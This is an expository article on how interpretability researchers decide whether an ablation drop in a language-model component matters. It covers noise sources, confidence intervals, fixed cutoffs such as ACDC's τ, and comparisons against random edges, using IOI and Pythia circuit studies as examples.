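# Statistical thresholds and noise in deciding whether an ablation drop matters

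## What an ablation drop measures and where its noise comes from

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain what a trained neural network does by examining its internal computations. One of their basic tools is ablation, which means replacing the output of part of the network while it runs and measuring how much worse the network does at a chosen task. A large drop in performance suggests that the network was using that part, and a drop near zero suggests that it was not. Many drops are somewhere in between, and since researchers usually report a list of the parts that matter, they need a rule for deciding which drops justify including a part.

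These networks are mostly transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector for each one, the residual stream. Attention heads carry information from one token's position to another, and MLP blocks process each position separately. Each head and block reads from the stream and adds its output back. At the end, the model converts the stream into logits, one score for every token in its vocabulary, from which it computes the probability of each possible next token.

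A model's components are its attention heads, its MLP blocks and sometimes the single neurons inside those blocks. Their outputs add up in a shared stream, so any component can influence any later one. Each such connection is an edge. A circuit is a subset of components and edges that carries out a particular task. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, add that a circuit should be sparse (a small part of the model) and causally responsible for the behaviour.

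### The indirect object identification task

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) uses the example prompt "When Mary and John went for a walk, John gave an apple to", where the next word should be "Mary". This task is called indirect object identification (IOI), and GPT-2 small, a model with 124 million parameters and 144 attention heads, does it well. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022) traced a circuit of 26 heads that is responsible for most of this behavior. Some of these heads detect that "John" has occurred twice. Others use that signal to direct the attention of the name mover heads away from "John", and the name movers then copy the remaining name to the output. Wang and colleagues generated their prompts by filling 15 templates with random names, places and objects.

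Their main measure of performance is the logit difference, here the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John", which equals the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. GPT-2 small averaged 3.56 over 100,000 prompts, and a difference of that size makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. The right name was more probable than the wrong one on 99.3% of prompts. Its average probability was only 49%, though, so much of the probability goes to words that are neither name, and the logit difference doesn't depend on how the model divides that probability among them.

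KL divergence covers the whole vocabulary. If P is the original model's distribution over next tokens and Q the ablated model's, then

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(t) · log [P(t) / Q(t)], summed over all tokens t.

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions match, and it rises with any departure from the original, including one that improves the answer. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compare it with the logit difference on the IOI task. If a head raises the logits of "Mary" and "John" equally, ablating it leaves the logit difference unchanged but increases the KL divergence, because probability moves from the names to other words. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, say that they trust the logit difference most when metrics disagree, because components add to the residual stream and so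 their effects on the logits roughly add up. They also warn that the logit difference can change because the right answer's logit fell or because the wrong answer's rose, and that only the separate logits show which.

### Three ways to remove a part

To ablate one name mover head on the Mary and John prompt, a researcher has to replace its output with something else. Zero ablation uses a vector of zeros, and mean ablation uses the head's average output over a set of prompts. Resample ablation uses the head's output on one other prompt, such as "When Gary and Nora went for a walk, Naomi gave an apple to", where no name repeats and there is no right answer to copy.

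Zero, mean and resample ablation remove different information. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) explain in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that mean and resample ablation delete only the information that varies across the prompts and keep whatever is constant. For example, a head's output loses "the name is Mary" but can keep "a name comes next". Zero ablation deletes both. Wang and colleagues preferred mean ablation because zero is an arbitrary value, since later components may depend on a head's average output as a constant offset, and because zero ablation gave them noisy results in practice. They averaged over prompts with three unrelated names, separately for each template so that the grammar stayed the same.

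A researcher can also ablate a single edge, so that one later component receives the replacement value while every other component still receives the original. This is a narrower intervention than replacing a head's output everywhere.

### Faithfulness, necessity and minimality

Faithfulness is how closely the circuit alone reproduces the full model's behaviour. When Wang and colleagues ablated the heads outside their circuit, the average logit difference fell by 0.46 from 3.56, so the circuit alone kept 87% of it.

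"Necessary" has two meanings that are easy to confuse. A component is necessary if ablating it alone damages the task, and a circuit is necessary if ablating all of it at once does. Neither implies the other. When Wang and colleagues ablated all the name mover heads together, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads, which normally do something else, took over the copying. Heimersheim and Nanda compare such backups to an OR gate, where removing one input has little effect because the other is enough. In an AND gate, removing any one input destroys the result, so ablating each input separately causes the full drop, and the separate drops sum to more than the drop from ablating them all together. Single-component drops are therefore a poor guide to what a group of components does.

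A large drop from ablating a whole circuit also doesn't show that every component in it matters. If twenty heads contribute to the task and six don't, ablating all twenty-six still causes a large drop. Li and Subramani measure necessity only for whole circuits. They take the accuracy lost by ablating the circuit, subtract the accuracy lost by ablating a random set of the same size and mix of component types, and divide by the intact model's accuracy.

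A minimal circuit contains no part that could be removed without loss, so the six idle heads would violate minimality. Shi and colleagues test for minimality by running the circuit alone, removing one edge from it and averaging the absolute change in score over prompts. This differs from a single ablation in the full model because any backups outside the circuit are already gone. Wang and colleagues used a looser criterion, under which a head belongs in the circuit if removing it matters after some suitable set of other heads has been removed. Every head in their circuit then had an effect of at least 1% of the original logit difference. Whether an effect that small can be distinguished from zero depends on how precisely it was measured.

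### Where the noise comes from

Once a researcher has chosen the prompt and the replacement value, nothing random remains, because the model's weights are fixed and the researcher reads the logits directly instead of sampling a word. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, ran a full pipeline of head ablations on GPT-2 small twice, and the result files matched byte for byte apart from a timestamp. Repeating a run therefore checks the software but does not measure uncertainty.

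Chance enters earlier, when the researcher samples the prompts. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, splits the variance of a benchmark score into prediction noise, which arises when a model gives different answers to the same question, and data noise, which arises because a different sample of questions would have given a different average. An ablation drop read from logits has no prediction noise, but it still has data noise. In Wang's example, two models answer 100 true-or-false questions with no randomness in their answers, and one gets 50 right and the other 52. The standard deviation of such a score is √(100 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 5 questions, so a gap of two is unremarkable. Likewise, a drop averaged over 100 IOI prompts is exact for those prompts, but researchers make claims about the task, and another 100 prompts from the same templates would give a different number.

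Replacement values are also drawn by chance. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) point out that an edge's effect can be computed exactly for one prompt and one corrupted counterpart, but varies randomly with the pair drawn. When they computed exact effects in GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was often close to half its mean. Sampling error is harder to detect in mean ablation. The average comes from a finite set of prompts (around seven per template in the original IOI work, according to Miller and colleagues), and every test prompt shares any error in it, so the spread between test prompts does not reveal that error.

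Changing the method also changes the drop, but this difference is not noise, and averaging over more prompts will not remove it. Logit difference and KL divergence measure different things, as do zero and mean ablation. Zhang and Nanda averaged over 500 IOI prompts and still flagged different heads depending on whether they corrupted the prompt by swapping a name or by adding random noise to its internal representation. Coding mistakes also change the drop, and the error bar can be narrow even when the drop is wrong. Huang found existing code that zeroed a slice of the attention block's output after the model had already mixed the heads together. Its drops had a correlation of 0.057 with the correct ones, and the two top-five lists had no head in common.

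Then there is approximation error. Exact ablation needs a separate run of the model for each edge and each prompt, which is expensive, so many researchers use attribution patching (EAP), which estimates every edge's effect from gradients. If a is the original activation, a′ the replacement and m the metric, then

drop ≈ (a − a′) · ∂m/∂a.

This approximation would be exact if the metric were linear in the activation. Because it isn't, the variant EAP-IG reduces the error by averaging the gradient over several points between the original and the corrupted input. Méloux and colleagues found that the standard deviation of an edge's score often exceeded its mean under EAP, but was about half the mean for exact effects. Doubling the standard deviation relative to the mean quadruples the number of prompts needed for the same relative precision. Even with more prompts, the average of the approximations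 can converge to the wrong value.

### The drop as an average, with an invented example

For prompt i, let dᵢ be the logit difference of the intact model minus that of the ablated model on the same prompt. A positive dᵢ means that the ablation did damage. With n prompts,

- the mean drop is d̄ = (1/n) Σ dᵢ
- the standard deviation is s = √[ Σ (dᵢ − d̄)² / (n − 1) ]
- the standard error is s/√n
- the 95% interval is d̄ ± 1.96 · s/√n.

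The standard deviation measures how much the drop varies from prompt to prompt, which more data will not eliminate. The standard error, which shrinks as 1/√n, measures how far the average drop is likely to be from the average over all possible prompts. If a researcher drew fresh prompts many times and computed a 95% confidence interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the average over all possible prompts. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives these formulas for comparing two models on the same questions, so they apply to an intact model and its ablated copy.

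Suppose the full model's logit difference is 3.0, and the researcher keeps a part only if ablating it causes a drop above a cutoff of 1% of that, or 0.03. Ablating one head gives a mean drop of 0.05 with s = 0.5.

| Prompts | Standard error | 95% interval | Above zero? | Above the 0.03 cutoff? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.05 | −0.05 to 0.15 | unsettled | unsettled |
| 400 | 0.025 | 0.001 to 0.099 | yes, barely | unsettled |
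| 2,500 | 0.01 | 0.030 to 0.070 | yes | yes, barely |

With 100 prompts, the data are compatible with a head that does nothing, one that slightly hurts performance, or one whose effect is five times the cutoff. Separating 0.05 from 0.03 requires an interval half-width of 0.02, which takes n = (1.96 × 0.5 / 0.02)² ≈ 2,400 prompts. That estimate is optimistic because it assumes the measured mean is exactly 0.05. If the true value is 0.05, the measured mean will fall below it about half the time, and the interval will then usually include the cutoff. By Miller's sample-size formula, an 80% chance of telling the two apart requires (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.5² / 0.02² ≈ 4,900 prompts.

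Running both models on the same prompts already reduces the standard error a great deal. Suppose the logit difference has a standard deviation of 1.5 across prompts in both the intact and the ablated model. Running the two models on separate sets of 100 prompts would give a standard error of about 0.21, four times the paired figure, because differences in difficulty between prompts would no longer cancel.

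Sampling noise determines the verdict on a part when its average effect is close to the cutoff and its effect varies widely between prompts. The invented head is hard to judge because its spread is ten times its mean. An edge with the same mean, but as steady as the exact effects that Méloux and colleagues measured, would have s of about 0.025, and about ten prompts would be enough to place it above the cutoff. Large effects are also easy to judge. The five heads that Huang selected had a mean drop of 0.412 in the log-probability of the right answer, with an interval of 0.353 to 0.474 on just 100 prompts.

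The formulas also assume that prompts are independent, but IOI prompts are not, because thousands of them come from the same 15 templates. Miller found that accounting for related questions made the standard error on one reading-comprehension benchmark about three times as large. If a head's effect depended entirely on the template, 2,500 prompts would provide no more information than 15 prompts, one from each template.

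There are three views of how to judge an ablation drop such as 0.05. On the first, the researcher fixes a cutoff on effect size in advance, as the circuit-finding algorithm ACDC does with its threshold τ. If the cutoff is 0.03, the researcher keeps the ablated head. On the second, the researcher can't interpret the drop without comparing it with a reference distribution of drops from ablating other parts, such as randomly chosen ones. On the third, the drop is an estimate, and the researcher should not decide until its uncertainty interval lies clearly on one side of the cutoff.

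## The view that a fixed cutoff on effect size is enough

The simplest way to judge an ablation drop is to apply a fixed cutoff, such as 1% of the model's logit difference or a rise of 0.05 in KL divergence.

The best argument for a fixed cutoff on effect size is that researchers want to know whether an effect is large enough to matter, which statistical significance doesn't measure. Suppose that ablating a head lowers the logit difference by only 0.001, with a standard deviation of 0.5 across prompts. About two million prompts would give an 80% chance of distinguishing that drop from zero. Wang and colleagues filled their IOI templates from 100 names and short lists of places and objects, so they could generate several times that many. Even if statistically significant, the drop would be only 0.03% of GPT-2 small's logit difference. Since every component writes to a stream that later components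 read, probably few edges have an effect of exactly zero. With enough prompts, a researcher who kept every significant edge would keep most of the model.

A cutoff also makes the trade-off between size and faithfulness explicit. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, describes finding a circuit as a search for a minimal subgraph that keeps performance within a chosen margin ε. Stating ε lets readers see that choice. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, introduced the ACDC algorithm and ran it at two cutoffs on a small model that fills in Python documentation. With τ = 0.005 it kept 258 of 1,377 edges, and the circuit's KL divergence from the full model was 0.33; with τ = 0.095 it kept 34 edges, and the divergence was 1.2. The smaller circuit is much easier to read, but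 it mostly fails at the task, with a mean logit difference of −1.7 against 0.48 for the full model. The 37-edge circuit that other researchers had worked out by hand scores −1.6. A reader who knows both τ and the divergence can decide which circuit is more useful.

### The minimality score for the IOI circuit

A cutoff needs a drop to compare with, and the drop from removing one head alone is misleading when backup heads can take over. This is why Wang and colleagues' criterion for minimality lets the researcher remove a set of other heads, K, before testing head v. If F is the average logit difference when only the named heads are left running and the rest are mean-ablated, then the minimality score in a circuit C is

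score(v, K) = | F(C without K and v) − F(C without K) |.

(The body of the paper gives a slightly different expression, but the figure caption and the appendix table use this one.) For example, if two identical chains of heads, C₁ and C₂, can each do the whole task, a researcher testing a head in C₁ sets K = C₂. Removing the head then destroys the behaviour, and the score is large.

In the IOI circuit, four heads steer the name movers away from the repeated name. One of them is head 7.9 (head 9 in layer 7). With the other three removed, the circuit's logit difference is 0.92, and removing 7.9 as well lowers it to 0.24. This drop of 0.68 is 19% of the full model's logit difference of 3.56. The smallest effect comes from two backup heads, 9.0 and 11.9, whose removal lowers the logit difference from 0.45 to 0.41, a drop equal to 1.1% of 3.56. The statement that every head matters by at least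 1% comes from these two heads. The 1% therefore describes the weakest measured effect, and Wang and colleagues did not set it as a cutoff beforehand. They did use a numerical cutoff to pick the eight backup heads, requiring an effect above 2% once the name movers were removed, and they call that choice arbitrary.

Because the formula takes an absolute value, a head can also pass when removing it improves the circuit's measured performance. With the other two name movers removed, taking out name mover 9.6 raised the logit difference from 1.91 to 2.11, yet the head passes with a score of 5.6%.

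Then there is the choice of K. The definition asks only for some K that gives v a high score, and a circuit of 26 heads offers 2²⁵, or about 34 million, possible sets for each head. If a researcher tries several sets and reports the largest score from the same prompts, the score is biased upward. Each measured score Ŝ(K) combines the true score S(K) with an error from the sample of prompts, and picking the largest favours sets whose errors happened to be large. If E is the average over repeated samples of prompts,

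E[ max Ŝ(K) ] ≥ max E[ Ŝ(K) ] ≥ max S(K).

The first inequality holds for any collection of noisy measurements. The second holds because the absolute value turns negative errors into positive scores.

The bias can be large when effects are small. Suppose a head does nothing under any K, and each measured effect has a standard error of 0.02 (a standard deviation of 0.5 over 625 prompts). A 1% cutoff is 0.036. With a single K chosen in advance, the head exceeds the cutoff by chance about 7.5% of the time. With the best of ten sets whose errors are independent, it does so 54% of the time. Real errors would be correlated, since the sets overlap and share prompts, so the true rate would lie between those figures. The simple remedy is to choose K on one batch of prompts and measure the score on another.

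For most heads, Wang and colleagues drew K from the head's own class, and for the rest they made what they call a more careful choice. They don't say that they took the largest score. The choice of K doesn't put a score of 19% in doubt, but the two heads at 1.1% are less secure, especially since they were tested with a K used for no other head.

### How ACDC applies its cutoff

ACDC automates the removal of edges, so it applies its cutoff thousands of times in one run. The researcher supplies the model's graph, a set of prompts, a corrupted version of each prompt, and the cutoff τ. For IOI, Conmy and colleagues used 50 prompts from a single template and paired each with a prompt containing three unrelated names.

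1. It takes the full graph G as its current circuit H and sorts the components from the output back to the input.
2. At each component it tests the incoming edges one at a time. By default it goes from later layers to earlier ones and, within a layer, from higher-numbered heads to lower-numbered ones.
3. It provisionally removes an edge and runs the model. This edge and all those removed earlier carry their values from the corrupted prompt, which is resample ablation.
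4. It computes the average KL divergence between the full model's predictions and the circuit's, and subtracts the divergence from before this removal. If the rise is below τ, the edge is gone for good. Otherwise the edge goes back in.
5. It moves to the next edge and never reconsiders an earlier decision, which is why computer scientists call such a procedure greedy.

In symbols, ACDC removes edge e when

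KL(G‖H without e) − KL(G‖H) < τ.

For example, suppose τ is 0.05 and the current circuit has a divergence of 0.20. Removing one edge raises the divergence by 0.03, to 0.23, so the procedure removes that edge. Removing the next edge would raise it by 0.07, to 0.30, so the procedure keeps that one. It always removes an edge if doing so lowers the divergence.

This simple rule reproduced a good deal of manual work. In the greater-than task, GPT-2 small must complete "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year. ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, and all 68 were in the circuit that researchers had found by hand. On IOI with τ = 0.0575, it kept nine heads, all among the 26 that Wang and colleagues had identified.

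Conmy and colleagues nevertheless report that ACDC is very sensitive to its settings and its metric. It recovered the IOI and greater-than circuits less well when it used each task's own metric instead of KL divergence. It found the IOI circuit's negative heads, which make the right answer less likely, only when τ was very small. At τ = 0.00398 it kept 443 edges, including edges to both negative heads, but it also kept heads not listed in the manual analysis. In the Python task, ACDC included head 1.2 in the circuit at τ = 0.005 but not at τ = 0.095.

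The main test of ACDC also avoided the choice of τ, by running the algorithm at many values and plotting the share of the known circuit it recovered against the share of other edges it wrongly kept. A good result means the algorithm does well over a range of cutoffs, but it doesn't show which value to use on a task nobody has solved by hand.

### Fixing the size or the faithfulness instead

Researchers who use attribution patching get a score for every edge at once, and they also need a place to stop. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, describe the usual procedure. The researcher averages each edge's score over the prompts, ranks the edges, and keeps the smallest set of top-ranked edges that reaches a target faithfulness on held-out prompts, generally 80% or more. They define faithfulness as

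f = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(G) − m(∅)],

where m is the logit difference, C the circuit, G the full model and ∅ the model with everything ablated. In their own experiments Rai and colleagues often fixed the size instead and kept the top 5% of edges.

These are cutoffs on effect size too, but the researcher no longer sets the effect size directly. Under a top-k rule, whether an edge is kept depends on how many other edges outrank it. The top 5% of a graph with 32,000 edges is 1,600 edges, even for a task like greater-than, where ACDC selected 68. Where the cutoff falls can also affect how stable the circuit is. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) changed only the names in IOI prompts and found that the top-k circuits from EAP overlapped less as k grew.

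A faithfulness target adapts the circuit's size to the task, but it gives no reason to include backup heads. Wang and colleagues tried a smaller IOI circuit without the backup or negative heads. It came within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference, while their complete circuit was off by 0.46. Anyone selecting for faithfulness would choose the smaller circuit and conclude that ten heads with a known role in the task don't matter.

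Another problem with ranking edges separately is that the top edges may not connect into a working path. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) compared ACDC with EAP-IG in Pythia, a family of open language models. In the four larger models, ACDC's circuits recovered 79–99% of the model's accuracy, while EAP-IG circuits with the same number of edges recovered 2–15%. This favours ACDC's use of a cutoff, because ACDC measures each edge in the circuit where the edge would have to work.

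### How the Pythia study chose τ

Bayat Makou and colleagues document their choice of τ in unusual detail. In their main task, copying, the model reads a series of unrelated words that begins to repeat and must supply the word that came next the first time. No one had worked out a reference circuit for this task in Pythia, so they chose τ by size and faithfulness alone.

For each of five models, they ran ACDC at 11 values of τ, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale from 10⁻² to 10⁻⁶. Each run nominally used 256 prompts, but the software processed only one batch, so the three largest models got 128, 96 and 64. They measured each circuit on 225 other prompts and kept the values of τ on the size-divergence frontier, where no other value gave both a smaller circuit and a lower KL divergence. They then discarded circuits with less than 80% of the model's accuracy, a divergence of 0.5 or more, or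 a size outside the range they expected for that model. A human reviewer picked one value per model from the rest.

| Model | Selected τ | KL divergence | Edges at next lower τ | Edges at selected τ | Edges at next higher τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 0.00158 | 0.238 | 590 | 436 | 295 |
| Pythia-160m | 0.000631 | 0.284 | 2,138 | 1,396 | 904 |
| Pythia-410m | 0.000251 | 0.285 | 5,949 | 3,444 | 2,073 |
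| Pythia-1b | 0.00158 | 0.485 | 1,425 | 939 | 551 |
| Pythia-1.4b | 0.000631 | 0.499 | 3,770 | 2,097 | 1,197 |

The last three columns show how much the cutoff matters. Raising τ from one value to the next, a factor of 2.5, shrinks the circuit by a factor of 2 to 3. In Pythia-1.4b, at least 2,573 of the 3,770 edges in the largest circuit (68%) are missing from the smallest, and the lowest such figure for any of the five models is 50%. So for at least half of the edges that ACDC kept at the lower cutoff, the choice of τ within a sixfold range determined whether the edge was kept or removed.

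Bayat Makou and colleagues consider their conclusions robust to this choice because a measure they call transfer efficiency changed by at most 5.5 percentage points between neighbouring cutoffs. Transfer efficiency is a circuit's average accuracy on prompts made of rarer or more common words, divided by its accuracy on the ordinary mix of words where they found it. This is a sensible check for their question, which was whether circuits specialise in rare or common words. But the ratio stays the same if both accuracies fall in proportion, and it describes the circuit as a whole. It can be stable while the list of edges changes a great deal, so it doesn't support a claim that any particular edge is necessary.

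Their formula for the rule, Equation 1, must be missing a subtraction. As printed, it has ACDC remove an edge when the *total* KL divergence after the removal is below τ. If ACDC had followed that rule, every finished circuit would have a divergence below τ on the prompts used to find it. But the 75 circuits in the study have divergences of 0.21 to 0.71 on test prompts, and the ones in the table exceed their τ by factors of about 150 to 1,100, far too much for a change of prompts to explain. Conmy and colleagues' rule compares τ with the rise in divergence, and the appendix to the Pythia study also describes ACDC as measuring a change. The difference matters to anyone reusing these numbers, because a τ of 0.001 is a strict limit on total divergence but a fairly loose one on the rise from removing a single edge.

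### Small drops can add up

Because ACDC limits only the rise from each removal, it sets no limit on the total. The full graph has a divergence of zero from itself, so the finished circuit's divergence is exactly the sum of the rises that the algorithm accepted:

KL(G‖H) = sum of the rises over all removed edges < (number of removed edges) × τ.

In Pythia-410m, ACDC removed about 77,000 edges at τ = 0.000251, so the rule alone guarantees only a divergence below 19. The actual divergence was far lower, at 0.285, so the average removal added about a seventieth of τ to it. But the total is still more than a thousand times τ, so hundreds or thousands of edges that each failed the cutoff must together have had an effect that none of them had alone.

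Interactions between edges can make this much worse. Chen and colleagues removed three edges from GPT-2 small by zero ablation and measured how often the model preferred the right name in IOI prompts. Removing any one edge left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but removing any two lowered it to about 31%, which is worse than guessing between the two names. A researcher who tested each edge separately in the full model and applied almost any cutoff would discard all three.

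ACDC partly guards against this, because it would test the second edge with the first already removed and so would measure the damage. Small effects that add up gradually need a different safeguard, such as checking the finished circuit's total divergence and lowering τ if that total is too high. Bayat Makou and colleagues did this with their limit of 0.5, in effect using one cutoff for edges and another for the circuit. That seems reasonable, but it means that τ alone was not enough.

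### The order of removal

ACDC tests each edge in the current circuit, so whether it keeps an edge depends on what it has already removed. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) notes this dependence when discussing ACDC's computational demands. Conmy and colleagues built a tiny transformer in which two heads feed an OR gate, so either head is enough. ACDC removed whichever head it tested first, because the other was still there, and then had to keep the second. The two heads have the same role, so only the testing order determined which one ACDC kept in the circuit.

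The same thing happens in real models. Chen and colleagues ran ACDC on the IOI task repeatedly with the cutoff fixed at τ = 0.00398, changing only the order in which it went through the heads within each layer. Heads are numbered arbitrarily, so the order should make no difference. The circuits had 353 edges on average, but only 174 edges appeared in all of them, while 608 appeared in at least one. ACDC therefore kept 71% of those 608 edges under some orders and dropped them under others.

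Repeating the search in different orders can partly average out the effect of order, as a defender of cutoffs can point out, but the researcher then has to decide how to combine the runs. In the OR gate, keeping only the edges that survive every order would discard both heads, and keeping those that survive at least one order would include both. The first rule finds parts that the circuit can't do without under any order tested, and the second finds parts that can do the job. The size of τ doesn't determine which of these a researcher should want.

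### What a value of τ means

A cutoff of 0.05 in logit difference and a cutoff of 0.05 in KL divergence are different demands, and no fixed conversion rate exists between them. Consider a model that chooses between just two names and gives each a probability of one half. If an ablation shifts the logit difference by δ, the KL divergence from the original is

KL = ln cosh(δ/2) ≈ δ²/8 for small δ.

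A shift of 0.1 gives a KL divergence of 0.00125, and a shift of 1 gives 0.12. Making the shift ten times larger makes the divergence about a hundred times larger, so a cutoff on KL divergence is comparatively lenient towards small effects.

The same τ can correspond to different effects on the logits even within a single ACDC run. Suppose earlier removals have already shifted the logit difference by 1, and removing another edge would shift it by a further 0.1 in the same direction. The divergence would rise from 0.120 to 0.144, an increase of 0.024. If ACDC had tested that edge first, the same shift would have raised the divergence by only 0.00125. With τ = 0.01, ACDC removes the edge if it tests it early but keeps it if it tests it late, even though the edge's effect on the logits is identical. This is a second reason ACDC's decisions can depend on the order in which it tests edges, and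 it applies even when there are no backups.

τ also does not carry over from one task to another. Bayat Makou and colleagues repeated their selection procedure on a grammar task, in which the model chooses between "is" and "are". For Pythia-70m and Pythia-410m, the procedure gave values about six times higher than it had for copying.

One reply is to state the cutoff as a proportion, as Wang and colleagues did when they reported effects as percentages of the original logit difference. This allows comparisons between tasks that use the same metric, and it shows how large the cutoff is relative to the original value, which a bare τ of 0.0575 doesn't. Another reply is to publish results for a range of cutoffs instead of relying on one. Readers can then see which edges stay in the circuit at every cutoff and which are included only at some.

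Sun goes further and drops the cutoff from the definition of a circuit. Sun's "soft circuit" keeps every edge and records the average change in the metric when that edge alone is ablated. This avoids arbitrary exclusions, though single ablations still understate the importance of anything with a backup. Sun still needed a cutoff later in the same work, after computing soft circuits for 64 kinds of addition problem in Google's Gemma-2-2b, to group together the kinds whose edge rankings had a correlation of at least α. At α = 0.4, all 64 kinds formed a single group. As α approached 1, nearly every kind was on its own, and 80% of the groups emerged between 0.58 and 0.79. Sun used 0.6 for the main analysis and supported the resulting groups with a separate method that doesn't depend on α.

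These replies make cutoffs more transparent, which may be enough for a researcher who only wants a small circuit that does the task. It's harder to defend a claim that a particular edge or head matters because its drop exceeded the cutoff. Wang and colleagues called their 2% cutoff arbitrary, the 80% faithfulness target is a convention, and a reviewer chose the Pythia values by judgement. None of these numbers came from measuring how large a drop the same model shows when a researcher ablates a component with no special role in the task.

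## The view that a drop must be compared with the drops from random parts

Removing almost any part of a trained network changes its output a little, whatever the task. On this view, a part matters only if removing it causes an unusually large drop compared with the reference distribution of drops from parts with no special role.

Huang made this comparison on a copying task, in which GPT-2 small reads four words, then the first three again, and must supply the fourth. Huang ablated each of the 144 heads separately, picked the five with the largest drops on half of the prompts, and measured those five on the other half. Their average drop in log-probability was the 0.412 mentioned earlier. Huang then drew 1,000 random sets of five heads. The drops for these sets averaged 0.029, and 90% of them lay between −0.033 and 0.113. Another 1,000 sets, made up of other heads from the same layers as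 the chosen five, averaged 0.051. A drop of 0.05 from a head in those layers is therefore ordinary, even if enough prompts would show that it is above zero.

None of the random sets did as much damage as the chosen five. If k of B random sets do at least as much damage, the p-value is (k + 1)/(B + 1), which here is 1/1,001, or about 0.001. That is the smallest value 1,000 draws can give, but it was easy to reach because the five heads came from the top of a ranking of all 144, and the ranking hardly changed between the two halves of the prompts (the rank correlation was 0.974). The top five of a stable ranking will do more damage than nearly every random five, even if all the drops are tiny. The p-value rules out luck as the reason these heads ranked highest, but the gap between 0.412 and 0.051 is better evidence that they matter.

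### A test for single edges

Shi and colleagues built this kind of comparison into a formal test of minimality. Write s(C, x) for the score of circuit C on prompt x, such as the logit difference in the IOI task. The effect of removing edge e is

δ(e, C) = average over prompts of | s(C, x) − s(C without e, x) |.

Ideally, the researcher would compare the drop with the drops from removing edges that the circuit doesn't need. But nobody knows which edges those are, since finding them is the purpose of the test. Shi and colleagues therefore add edges that are probably useless and then remove one of them.

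1. They draw a random path through the model from its input to its output, and add it to the circuit. The path must bring in at least one new edge. They call the result an inflated circuit.
2. They pick one of the new edges at random, remove it from the inflated circuit and compute its δ.
3. They repeat this to get 1,000 reference edges, or 10,000 for the two circuits in GPT-2 small.
4. They count how many reference edges have a smaller δ than the edge they are testing.

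The null hypothesis is that the edge matters more than most of the reference edges:

H₀: P( δ(e, C) > δ(reference edge, inflated circuit) ) > q*, with q* = 0.9.

If the edge outranks T of the n reference edges, then

p = P(X ≤ T), where X is binomial with n trials and success probability 0.9.

If p is small, the edge outranks too few reference edges for the null hypothesis to be believable, and the researcher calls the edge unnecessary. The significance level is 0.05 divided by the number of edges tested (the Bonferroni correction). The whole circuit fails if any of its edges is found unnecessary.

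Suppose a circuit has 100 edges, which makes the corrected level 0.0005, and the researcher draws 1,000 reference edges. An edge then stays if it outranks at least about 867 of them. One that outranks 950 stays, and so does one that outranks 880, because an edge expected to outrank 900 could easily outrank only 880 by chance. An edge that outranks only 600 counts as unnecessary.

### Results for six circuits

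Shi and colleagues applied this test to six circuits, together with two idealized tests of whole circuits. The equivalence test checks whether the circuit and the full model outscore each other about equally often. The independence test checks whether the model's scores with the circuit ablated are statistically unrelated to its normal scores, as they should be if nothing relevant to the task remains. Two of the circuits come from Tracr, a compiler that turns short programs into transformers, so researchers know in advance which edges the computation uses.

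| Circuit | Model | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracr, counting the share of x's | compiled transformer | pass | pass | pass |
| Tracr, reversing a sequence | compiled transformer | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction (continuing a repeated phrase) | 2-layer transformer | fail | pass | pass |
| IOI | GPT-2 small | fail | fail | fail |
| Greater-than | GPT-2 small | fail | fail | fail |
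| Docstring (Python argument names) | 4-layer transformer | fail | fail | contradictory |

The Docstring circuit passes the minimality test in the main text and its table of results, but in an appendix only the induction and Tracr circuits pass, and fewer than half of the Docstring edges differ significantly from the reference edges. In the table's caption, a tick means a rejected null hypothesis, although in all three tests a rejection counts against the circuit. Both contradictions appear in the version that Shi and colleagues published at the NeurIPS conference, so the Docstring result remains unresolved.

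The circuit might pass, according to the main text, because the reference edges in this small model all have effects close to zero, so an edge can outrank them with a tiny effect. Shi and colleagues were able to remove a few Docstring edges without hurting faithfulness. Comparing an edge with random edges therefore doesn't remove the worry behind fixed cutoffs that an effect can be real but too small to matter.

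Shi and colleagues also measured the combined effect of removing the unnecessary edges. They removed more and more edges from each circuit, starting with those with the smallest δ, and tracked its faithfulness. The greater-than circuit could lose about 50% of its edges and the IOI circuit about 20% with little change in faithfulness. The IOI circuit's faithfulness did not worsen steadily as they removed edges, which they link to the heads that push the model away from the right answer.

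This second experiment is important because δ describes one edge at a time, which can be misleading when there are backups. Even a circuit in which every edge matters can contain a smaller combination that works as well. Ruling that out requires testing every combination. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) reports doing so for 19 circuits of at most 13 edges, which took 5,952 tests. The circuits were this small only because further training had concentrated each behaviour in a few edges. Without that training, the smallest of the matched circuits had 68 edges, which allow about 3 × 10²⁰ combinations.

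### What a pass is worth

A circuit passes the minimality test unless the evidence shows that one of its edges is unnecessary, so weak evidence helps it pass. In most statistical tests, weak evidence makes it harder to claim an effect, because the researcher has to reject the hypothesis that there is none.

This problem grows as the number of reference edges falls. In the 100-edge example, a researcher with 10,000 reference edges calls an edge unnecessary once about 11% of the reference edges have a larger effect. The threshold rises to 13% with 1,000 reference edges and 60% with ten, at which point an edge of average effect would pass more often than not. Shi and colleagues drew enough reference edges to avoid this.

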